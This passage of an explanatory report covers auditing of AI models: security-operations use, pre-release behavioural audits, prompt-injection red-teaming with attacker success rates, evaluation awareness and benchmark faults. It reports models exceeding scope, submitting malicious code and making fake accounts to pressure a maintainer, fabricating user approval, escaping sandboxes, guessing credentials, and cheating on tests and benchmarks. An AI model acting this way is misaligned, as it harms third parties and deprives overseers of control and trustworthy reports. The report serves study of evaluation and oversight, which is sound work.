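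False alarms also persisted. One manager's model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night. As with the students' tunnels, the model lacked a fact that everybody in the SOC knew. About half the interviewees blamed such errors on missing context, and several doubted that their SOCs were organised well enough to supply it.

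Many of the safeguards they described did not exist yet. Almost all suggested having the model look up the organisation's own documents before answering, but only one was doing so. Almost all said running models on their own machines would prevent data leaks, yet 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud models in their SOCs. They said they could not wait because competitors and attackers were adopting AI so quickly.

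These are perceptions, and the interviewers influenced some of them. They asked people to rate five risks, including over-reliance, so its high rating does not show how often people would have mentioned it unprompted. They also recruited people already experienced with language models, so 19 out of 25 is not an adoption rate. The conversations centred on general-purpose chatbots. An agent that can look up the backup schedule might avoid that false alarm, but it also gives a busy analyst more reason to skip the check.

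### Microsoft's figures from live operations

Microsoft says in its marketing that organisations using Security Copilot "report a 30% reduction in mean time to resolution", the average time taken to close an incident. A footnote attributes the figure to Microsoft's own November 2024 study. In that study, Microsoft found that adopting the tool was associated with a 30.13% shorter resolution time, but cautioned that the study could not establish the cause.

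A second study, *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025), looked at four other measures: the number of alerts per incident, the chance that a closed incident would be reopened, the time taken to classify an alert about leaked data, and the time taken to resolve conflicts between rules for managing devices. All four were better where organisations had adopted the tool. The researchers, all at Microsoft, again warn that they cannot conclude the tool was responsible, because of other differences they could not observe.

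A before-and-after comparison could credit the tool with an improvement it did not cause. Suppose a company normally takes seven hours to resolve an incident, but a wave of attacks pushes the average to ten. The company buys an AI assistant, the wave passes, and the average returns to seven. Comparing the two periods would show a 30% improvement even if nobody had used the assistant. Comparing the company with others that did not buy the assistant would account for changes that affected all of them, such as a month with fewer attacks, but not for changes specific to the buyer, such as hiring more analysts or cleaning up its detection rules at the same time.

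The measures are also ambiguous. Microsoft says in its marketing that Copilot reduces the number of alerts per incident by 23% and that this lets analysts stop attacks earlier. The number could fall because analysts stopped intruders sooner or because the detection rules changed. A SOC could also lower its average resolution time by wrongly dismissing more alerts, since the average doesn't take into account whether each resolution was right.

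Other vendors' figures rest on weaker evidence. *Gen AI Operationalized in a Global SOC Leads to a 34% Increase* promotes a gain in "productivity" at Proficio, which runs SOCs for its customers. Proficio built the test environment, ran the test and sells the service, so the figure is a self-report. The practitioners in the interviews rated reports and summaries as useful and feasible now. Vendors of SOC agents most want to sell incident analysis, but most of the practitioners thought that models could not yet be trusted with it.

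### Who answers for a wrong dismissal

In the university SOC, the analyst who signed the report was responsible for the decision, even if the agent had supplied wrong information.

Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent closes alerts itself. One security chief in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* asked, "If an LLM makes a mistake, who is responsible?", and listed the analyst, the SOC manager, the chief security officer and the vendor as candidates. Among the interviewees in Europe, one believed that no regulations applied, while another thought regulations ruled out automation.

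A SOC can also hand over decisions to a model unintentionally. A manager described how people get used to a model that works well, skip a review because that is easier, and keep skipping it until the model is making decisions that nobody formally assigned to it. The analyst is still officially responsible but no longer examines the evidence. Interviewees added that sharing a decision with an AI system can make people feel less accountable for it.

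If a dismissed alert turns out to have been an attack, investigators will want to know what the agent searched for, what it found, which model and instructions it used, and what the analyst changed. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026) lists record retention and role assignment among the decisions managers have to make about such systems. One of the tools that Hahn and colleagues built, which drafts reports on the causes of incidents, logs its inputs, the documents it consulted, its output and the analysts' comments. It can add entries to the log but not alter old ones.

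The university's agent kept a similarly full record, but the SOC's managers were not allowed to read the research logs, a rule meant to protect the analysts taking part. The managers could read the filed tickets, but analysts had deleted the agent's statements of uncertainty from about a quarter of them. Someone reviewing a wrong dismissal in one of those tickets would have seen no sign that the agent had been unsure. Keeping the original draft with the ticket would solve this.

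Records also have to last long enough to investigate intrusions that are discovered late. eSentire's agreement with OpenAI required data to be deleted after 30 days. If an intrusion had been discovered two months later, the company would have had to rely on its own copy of its analysts' questions and GPT-4's answers.

### The attacks nobody found

An agent that dismisses a real attack can improve almost every measure in these studies, because the ticket closes quickly, the analyst reuses the draft, and the average resolution time falls. The rate of reopened incidents comes closest to counting mistakes, but an incident is reopened only if somebody notices the error, so an attack that stays hidden after being dismissed still counts as a success.

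The university analysts closed 71 of their 108 tickets as harmless. Even if independent experts had reviewed all 71 and found no attacks, the true rate of wrong dismissals could still have been as high as 4%, about 200 times the limit of one in 5,000 from the earlier cost example. Establishing that the rate is close to that limit would take a much larger study. Outsiders cannot simply reanalyse this one, because the tickets contain details that would help an attacker and a non-disclosure agreement keeps them private.

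Banstola and colleagues suggest hiring independent analysts to redo some of the tickets. If those analysts could not see the earlier verdicts, their disagreements with them would give a first estimate of how often the agent and its users both miss an attack. When a SOC discovers an intrusion, it could also check whether the agent had dismissed any of the early alerts. Neither method would find an attack that set off no alert. A SOC can measure those misses by having its own testers stage attacks without warning the analysts, because the testers know what they did and when.

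## What auditing agents find in models before release

Nobody has a complete list of a new commercial model's faults to check an audit against. Most of the evidence about audits before release comes from system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a model. Some comes from later incidents that revealed faults an audit had missed.

### From 111 scenarios to 2,100

Anthropic used auditing agents in its 2025 assessments of Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to study behaviours such as self-preservation and whistleblowing (disclosing an organisation's apparent wrongdoing without being asked). It also adapted them for an exchange with OpenAI, in which each company tested the other's models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used an early copy of Petri to build some of its tests of Sonnet 4.5.

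Anthropic compared 14 models from several companies on 111 seed instructions when it released Petri. Average scores for misaligned behaviour ranged from about 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini to about 0.44 for the worst models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic ranked Sonnet 4.5 first by a slight margin, but said the comparison was less precise because Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was being tested.

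In a follow-up on whistleblowing, the agents gave each model a routine job at a fictional organisation and hid evidence of wrongdoing in its files. Some models tried to report it when they had powerful tools, broad access to information and explicit freedom to act alone. They sometimes did so even when the "wrongdoing" was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. When the researchers changed one feature of the scenario at a time, taking away the model's freedom to act usually reduced attempts to report the most.

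Anthropic released Petri 2.0 in January 2026 with 70 new scenarios and changes meant to make scenes more realistic. Its internal audits grew faster. By April 2026, each model went through 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 scenarios, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the company's method. By September, the figures were about 4,100 sessions and 2,100 scenarios.

### The audit of Claude Mythos 5.1

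The September figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These are the same model with different safeguards, and Mythos 5.1 has fewer restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. An older model, Mythos 5, and a variant of it trained to be helpful without the usual refusals acted as investigators. Mythos 5 also judged the transcripts.

Unlike in the original Petri, the investigator could give the target real tools in a sandbox (an isolated computer) instead of inventing their results. Some sessions included copies of Anthropic's own code, and some continued real sessions in which a model had done something reckless. The judge then scored each transcript on several dozen qualities, so even a conversation about personal finance received a score for political propaganda. Anthropic therefore considers the averages useful mainly for comparing models.

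On that basis, Mythos 5.1 did better overall than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had described in July as its most aligned model to date. It was more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not check. It was less likely than earlier models to ignore an explicit constraint or to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

Human experts also read hundreds of transcripts, and Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1. In one case, the model needed the user's explicit approval before deleting something, and it made up a quotation from the user. Such workarounds appeared in fewer than one in 10,000 of the monitored responses. The audit had also found Mythos 5.1 slightly more willing than Opus 5 to get around a requirement for human approval. Because these related findings came from very different sources, they are better evidence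 together than either is alone.

A review of the training found that some tasks opened on a login screen without supplying a password, so the model earned rewards for guessing one. When Anthropic tested for this behavior on other tasks, every production Claude model tried to guess or obtain credentials every time. Anthropic then checked all of its training environments for computer use and found that around half rewarded cheating or made it possible. Staff first noticed the problem when reading training records by hand. Automated checks had passed these environments earlier, partly because the models running the checks were too weak to find the cheats.

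### Faults that outsiders found first

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. The following month, AISI discovered that Mythos 5 had acted against real people during a security test in which its task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

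UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says the model caused no real-world harm.

The audit's average may have been correct and still given no warning of this incident. AISI had given the model internet access and a hard hacking task, with Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. If few of the audit's scenarios resembled that test, averaging could have hidden very bad behaviour in those few, as it hid two of the three saboteurs in Anthropic's earlier test. After this and other incidents in security tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

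It also added scenarios about escaping from a sandbox. Mythos 5.1 tried to escape about as often as Opus 5 and significantly less often than Mythos 5. The next card, for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the card's contents, which include a measure of the model's willingness to publish harmful content in public software registries. Mythos 5 had tried to do something similar.

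An outside tester also found that Fable 5.1 had left its sandbox in one of thousands of trials. The model used a compiler, which turns code into a form a computer can run, to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rates the incident as minor because the model hid nothing and changed nothing outside the test. When the tester searched its old records, it found that Fable 5 had done the same thing on the same test.

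Anthropic acknowledges that its own evaluations did not catch these incidents. It lists several gaps in the audit's coverage, including very long tasks, teams of agents, languages other than English, and tasks that are impossible without breaking the rules. More scenarios could fill those gaps but would help less with rare faults. Anthropic accepts that no feasible number of sessions could measure the rarest behaviours well.

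OpenAI also built a test in response to an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation before staff can use such a model internally, and it monitors the full record of what the model does, according to its safety overview.

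### Agents that attack the model

Other agents test whether an attacker can take control of a model through prompt injection. The security company Gray Swan makes one called Shade, which searches for hidden instructions that work and learns from its failures. Anthropic reports Shade's results against several models in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan had trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios using earlier Claude models, and it then built a stronger version that trained for longer on a wider range of attacks.

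The safeguard in this table is a filter that checks a model's tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. All figures are for models that reason before answering.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Earlier attacker, with filter | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 2.1% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 2.4% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
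| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 0.4% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Opus 5 looked more than three times as resistant as Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker, but was the least resistant model against the stronger one. A low success rate in a single test therefore can't show whether the model is robust or the attacker is weak.

The filter stopped most individual attempts but was much less effective against repeated ones. It cut the stronger attacker's success rate per attempt against Fable 5.1 from 57% to 13%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the filter. The test is deliberately harsh. Anthropic points out that real attackers seldom get to practise on the exact system they are attacking, and that making 200 attempts would make them easier to detect.

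Many of the answers also came from a different model. When Fable 5.1's safeguards detect a request about hacking, they pass it to the older Opus 4.8, which happened to about 64% of requests in the stronger test. All the successful attacks in that test were on Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is encouraging, but the attacks in those requests may have been weaker, since the hacking detector had let them through. The safeguard against hacking requests had made the attacks in this test more likely to succeed, and Anthropic says it is working on how its safeguards interact.

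The results were better when the model used a web browser. Hidden instructions succeeded in 29 of 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 without safeguards and in none with all safeguards on. But the attacks had been developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt to the safeguards. On a separate benchmark run by Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against the most resistant model from another company. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of attacks can give a false sense of security, and the 36 scenarios out of 40 support this warning.

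OpenAI uses similar methods. Its tests of GPT-6 Astra's safeguards included automated evaluations with the company's own attackers, according to OpenAI.

### How often models recognise a test

Auditors measure evaluation awareness in two ways. The simpler is to have a judge model look for remarks by the target that a scenario seems like a test. Such remarks have complicated audits since the first Petri comparison. Futurism's *Out of Alignment* reported that, after Sonnet 4.5 questioned some of its tests, Anthropic conceded that it needed more realistic scenarios.

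Counting a model's remarks about being tested is an unreliable way to measure how often it recognises a test. Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected users in April 2026, made about 30% more of these remarks than Opus 4.6. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, another outside summary of Anthropic's findings, most of the increase came from more frequent refusals and a change in how the model worded them. A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it. GPT-6 Astra voiced much more awareness of being tested than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Transformer, a publication about AI policy, notes that the true difference may be larger because Astra writes down less of its reasoning.

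In the second method, Anthropic has an investigator read the model's activations through the tool that turns them into ordinary text. In one audit session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become dependent on it. It behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and suggesting a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but the descriptions of its activations included phrases such as "reward-model scoring example". These descriptions can contain invented details, so one example is weak evidence.

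In audits of recent Claude models, a judge gave 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts a score of 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A score of 6 means the judge linked the model's recognition of a test to a particular choice it made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) took these figures from the system card and objected that the card does not say how the choices changed. The audit makes a model look safer than it is if the model behaved better because it recognised a test, but could exaggerate the danger if the model behaved worse because it thought nothing was real.

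### What recognising a test does to behaviour

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Fable 5.2 on a task that offers an opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs. When one added line said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

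Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. At OpenAI, they compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. In the tests, an agent working on a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide whether to go on. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests. The gap was widest for the models that most often guessed wrongly what a test was for.

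Hsu and Arnesen then told models that they were being tested, which had no significant effect. Telling them the test's correct purpose raised their scores substantially, and telling them a false one lowered them. This may explain why peralice's single line, which named agents' behaviour as the thing being measured, was so effective. It also suggests that counting how often a model suspects a test misses an important part of the problem, which is what the model thinks the tester wants.

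In the AISI incident, a model's belief that it was being tested went along with worse behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the test in a simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. So the belief looks at least partly like an excuse. Models from other companies did similar things to a lesser degree. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model said it thought the scene was fake.

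Good behaviour is harder to interpret than misbehaviour. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to GPT-6 Astra, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" either way, as Transformer reported. UK AISI was similarly cautious about its finding that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously sabotaged research on AI safety. Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in the investigation of the incident, but Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether this was due to better training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

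### Making the scenes more realistic

The obvious remedy is to give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. Petri 2.0 included changes for this purpose, and in March 2026 Anthropic introduced the realism win rate, which measures how easily an audit transcript can be told apart from one of real use. Its researchers used it to test whether giving the auditing agent material from real deployments made its scenarios more convincing. The Mythos 5.1 audit used sandboxes, internal code and real sessions for the same purpose.

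Each of these approaches has a drawback. Anthropic uses real sessions sparingly because too many would limit the audit to a few situations, and because a transcript begun by one model can look odd to another. Flaws in a sandbox can still reveal that it is a test.

Despite this work, internal signs of recognition have risen from 32% of transcripts to 43% over the models released since July. The share might have been even higher without the work, but the rise suggests that models are getting better at spotting tests at least as fast as auditors are getting better at disguising them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

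### Training against the audit

An audit score can also mislead if developers train the model to improve it. A company that rewards a model for low deception scores could get a more honest model, or one that is honest only in scenarios that resemble the audit, and the score would be low in either case.

Anthropic ran a large experiment on this in 2026 by having Claude do the training. It chose ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception, sycophancy and violations of privacy, and gave Claude several public benchmarks for each, typically three to five. Claude worked on one failure at a time. It searched the literature, proposed a method and some training data, trained a model, read the scores and tried again. Anthropic measured success by the share of the safety gap that a method closed:

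share closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. A model that went from 60 to 90 out of 100, for example, would have closed 75% of the gap. For deception in a small open model, Claude averaged 85% over several runs, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers averaged 20%. The researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their proposals after seeing a score. Claude made more than 150 attempts in one of its runs, so the comparison mostly shows the value of being able to try again.

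Repeated attempts also make the scores suspect. Suppose 150 methods are equally good and each measured score is typically off by two points. The method with the highest score will probably appear about five points better than it is, even if nobody cheated.

Anthropic checked in several ways whether the gains existed only on the benchmarks. It tested the best methods on Petri and on other benchmarks that Claude had not seen. It rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, since a model could look safe by refusing everything. It also tried the methods on models up to 4.7 times as large. The best methods passed all these checks, which is good evidence that Claude had not merely taught the models the answers. However, the hidden benchmarks measured the same ten failures, and Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would persist after extensive further training on other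 tasks.

Claude itself sometimes cheated. Anthropic had recently learned that it could cheat by getting the test answers from a remote server or reporting only its best results. A monitor, Claude Opus 4.8, found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most attempts, because the model usually wrote down what it was planning. Monitors may not keep catching most attempts, because in tests where a model had to carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos 5.1 ranked among the best of Anthropic's released models or outperformed them all.

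In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training. Anthropic takes this as an early sign that a weaker model could help to align a stronger one. If developers adopt the method, though, they will be training models against the public benchmarks and Petri, so audits that use these tools will provide weaker evidence.

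For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it kept the tools, prompts and detailed scenarios of its assessment separate from those used in training, except where it marked otherwise. This keeps the model from practicing on the audit, but training could still gradually fit the model to it, because the company tested versions of the model throughout training and could change the training in response. The model may also learn to think about graders in general. In about 5% of training episodes meant to teach good conduct, Mythos 5.1 wrote about how a grader might mark it, although the prompt had not mentioned one.

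The same question applies to the test on which GPT-6 Astra scored 0%, the best possible score. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to clarify which evaluations it had built after training and how this test related to training and to the incident that prompted it. OpenAI also added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

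### Should a company's models audit its next one?

Anthropic has practical reasons to use its own models as auditors. They are among the most capable available, which matters because weak checkers missed the faulty training tasks. Anthropic can also give them access that an outsider would struggle to get. The investigator in the Mythos 5.1 audit could consult a library of material on how Anthropic's staff use Claude, work with the company's code, and write part of the target's private reasoning, which customers cannot do. The company can also run the audit repeatedly while it can still change the model.

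The main technical objection is that related models may share blind spots, as models from the same developer tend to make the same mistakes. Mythos 5, which investigated and judged its successor, attacked real people in AISI's test. A judge that found such behaviour excusable would not report it in another model. There is some evidence against this worry, since Mythos 5 as judge rated itself worse than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. It can evidently recognise some of its own faults, but its scores would not reveal any that it does not see as faults.

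Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review a near-final draft of the alignment assessment, with access to many of its internal discussions. The review called the draft accurate and "unusually candid". It also disclosed that staff had grouped the sandbox incident with two other observations that the draft mentioned only in aggregate, and that the list of blind spots left out some known gaps. Anthropic published these reservations and replied that it needed other organisations' permission to describe the two observations. The review gave readers information missing from the assessment, but Anthropic chose the reviewer, wrote its instructions and decided to publish the result, so the review is no substitute for an independent check.

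Outside auditors have a different commercial position from internal ones and often use different methods, and in 2026 they caught the incidents that the internal audit missed. But they depend on the company for access. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had for the first time left AISI out of its pre-release tests. According to Mowshowitz, the card for Mythos 5.2 two months later again had a section on AISI's testing.

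Access can also come with conditions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed how far Mythos 5.2 could automate AI research (METR, 2026). It worked without payment, using the same kind of interface as customers and some information from Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR disclosed these conditions.

Outside evaluators also make mistakes. AISI had deliberately left internet access on in the test that went wrong, as was its standard practice at the time. Gray Swan had mislabelled some of the results in Anthropic's earlier system cards. An outside body may also use much the same auditor as the company. If it runs Petri with a Claude model as investigator and judge, it does not share Anthropic's commercial interest in the result, but it may still miss whatever Claude misses.

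## Agents that check benchmark scores and performance in use

A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks on which the model's final answer passed an automatic check. It doesn't show how the model reached its answers or whether the check was fair. An agent can investigate both by reading the test records and examining the tasks.

### Why a score can mislead

Most leading AI developers used to report their models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Each task describes a fault in a real open-source program. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests that will be used to grade it. Those tests come from the fix that the program's developers made.

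Those tests can reject correct answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task in which a tool called Pyreverse has to read type hints, the notes programmers add about what kind of data a function takes. The tests load a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working fix that uses a different name fails. In another task, the description covers only one of the three faults whose repairs the tests check.

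Tests can also accept poor answers. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of the kind of software used in SWE-bench reviewed AI-written fixes for the benchmark's tasks. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected half of the fixes that passed the tests. METR doesn't see this as a fundamental limit on the models, which might do better with human feedback.

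A model may have seen the answers in training, or it may find a shortcut during the test. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found eight runs in which an agent looked up the answer online instead of working it out. Other agents wrote plausible values directly into their programs to pass the tests. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, dropped the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

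A low score can be just as misleading. A model takes these tests through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions and runs its commands. In Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, GPT-4o's score on the InterCode benchmark rose from 68.6% to 78% after the researchers installed missing software packages. On three benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues studied, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Some successful runs also ran into obstacles, so removing the obstacles would not have turned every failure into a success.

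### How an agent checks a task

Suppose an agent is checking the Pyreverse task. It starts with the description, the tests, the developers' repair, and transcripts of models attempting the task, which record every message, command and result. The agent notices that several of the models' fixes failed with the same error before any test of type hints ran, because the tests could not find `get_annotation`.

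The agent searches the task description for that function name and doesn't find it. It then reads the nearby code, because the task would still be fair if a programmer could work out the name from that code. If a programmer couldn't, the agent can rename the function in one of the failed fixes and run the tests again. A pass would confirm that the name was the only problem. The agent reports the fault, cites the files that show it, and suggests a correction. A person then decides whether the task is broken.

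Looking for shortcuts requires searching thousands of transcripts. Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, uses a language model to read each transcript and flag those that match a written description, such as "the agent copied the answer from a published dataset". Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with a broad question, reading examples, and narrowing the description until it gives clear conditions. They then recommend comparing the model's labels with human ones on transcripts that were not used to write the description.

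Kapoor and colleagues used Docent on transcripts from four benchmarks and checked samples of its flags by hand. The flags were correct in 87% of 49 cases on one benchmark, 94% of 36 on another and all 31 on a third. They did not measure how many cases Docent missed, because that would have required reading long unflagged transcripts, so the count of eight looked-up answers is a minimum. Using Docent, they also found that a scaffold supplied with the customer-service benchmark τ-bench included real test tasks among its worked examples. They had to discard their runs with that scaffold, which had cost about $1,000.

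*Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, uses AI tools to find cheating in its own tests.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove bad tasks from an earlier benchmark. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026, progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks had caused the slowdown.

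OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced human software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks the tests required unstated details, in 26 they checked for features the description left out, and seven had other problems.

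The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed. If the other 362 tasks were sound, the 82 faulty tasks would make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that could solve none of them would score at most 83.6%, so a top score of 80.9% left little room to improve. Choosing tasks this way would also miss many tests that are too lenient, because models usually pass those.

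OpenAI used GPT-5 as an agent to investigate whether three other models had already seen the answers to benchmark tasks. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, tests and correct repair, and had it question the models for up to 15 turns. A judge model rated how much each model revealed about the task. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

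All three models reproduced the repair or details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both for one task when given only its identification number. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model could reproduce in this way, so the audit shows that the scores were contaminated but not by how much. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one, it recalled which version of the software had introduced an option that the tests required but the description didn't clearly ask for.

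### Its replacement was faulty too

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew the recommendation in July. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

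Agents did much more of the work this time. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. Investigator agents, which could access the code and run tests, examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task.

The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The two groups disagreed most about lenient tests, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. So the agents were weakest at finding lenient tests, which make scores too high. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher than either figure.

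OpenAI also has an interest in the result, because a developer gains when a task its model failed turns out to be unfair. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that OpenAI published the audit as it released GPT-5.6 Sol. The engineers' separate review makes OpenAI's interest less of a concern, although OpenAI organised that review as well.

### How many faults agents find

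Two research teams have tested auditing agents against faults that people had confirmed. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi et al., 2026) introduces Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), an agent that inspects a benchmark's files. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang et al., 2026) introduces BenchGuard, which gives a model all the parts of a task at once and prompts it to look for contradictions between them.

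| Benchmark | Confirmed faults | ABA | BenchGuard, best single model | BenchGuard, five models together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 21 | 14 (67%) | Not tested | Not tested |
| BixBench (50 tasks) | 24 | 15 (63%) | 13 (54%) | 20 (83%) |
| ScienceAgentBench | 12 | 10 (83%) | 10 (83%) | 11 (92%) |

These figures count only exact matches. The first two rows are better evidence because other experts had found those faults independently. High recall on ScienceAgentBench is unsurprising because BenchGuard's own audits had discovered the 12 faults, which the benchmark's developers then confirmed.

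Using five models helped on BixBench, but less than it would have if their misses were unrelated. In that case, their individual recall rates imply that about one fault in 24 would have escaped all five models, but four did. The 50 tasks took under $15 and 12 minutes, but the models produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates, and somebody had to sort out the real faults.

Agents also found faults that the experts had overlooked. One BixBench task asks for all the genes that differ significantly between two groups, but the reference solution silently leaves out two samples. All five models detected the omission. Tu and colleagues suggest that a task's author may think such a choice too obvious to mention.

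Wang and colleagues ran ABA on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major faults in 25.7% of them. The share was lowest in mathematics, at 13.2%, and highest in safety and alignment, at 42.2%, where scoring often relies on judge models. When people checked 56 of the major faults, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. If the 73% rate held across all the benchmarks, the true share of faulty tasks would be about 19%. In a sample from SWE-bench Verified, where ABA could also read transcripts, people fully agreed with 23 of 25.

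### What happens when the faulty tasks are removed

Kirgis and colleagues examined the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer and must follow the airline's policy. They looked for tasks that almost every model failed, especially those on which better models did worse. They used judge models to assess from the transcripts whether the grading was correct, and they checked each task by hand.

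They found errors in 25 tasks. In nine, the expected answer broke the policy the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the marking. Removing these tasks raised the average share of tasks that 13 models solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Most of that increase is arithmetic. The original score amounts to 10.4 tasks out of 50 and the new one to 10 out of 25, so the models almost never solved the discarded tasks consistently. Removing any 25 tasks that models nearly always fail would double the score, whether or not the tasks were faulty. The result therefore depends on the hand check being accurate. Another team had independently reported many of the same errors, which gives the check some support.

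Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but the transcripts also showed that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when an airline customer pressed for a refund or upgrade that the policy did not allow.

### Bloom and its agreement with people

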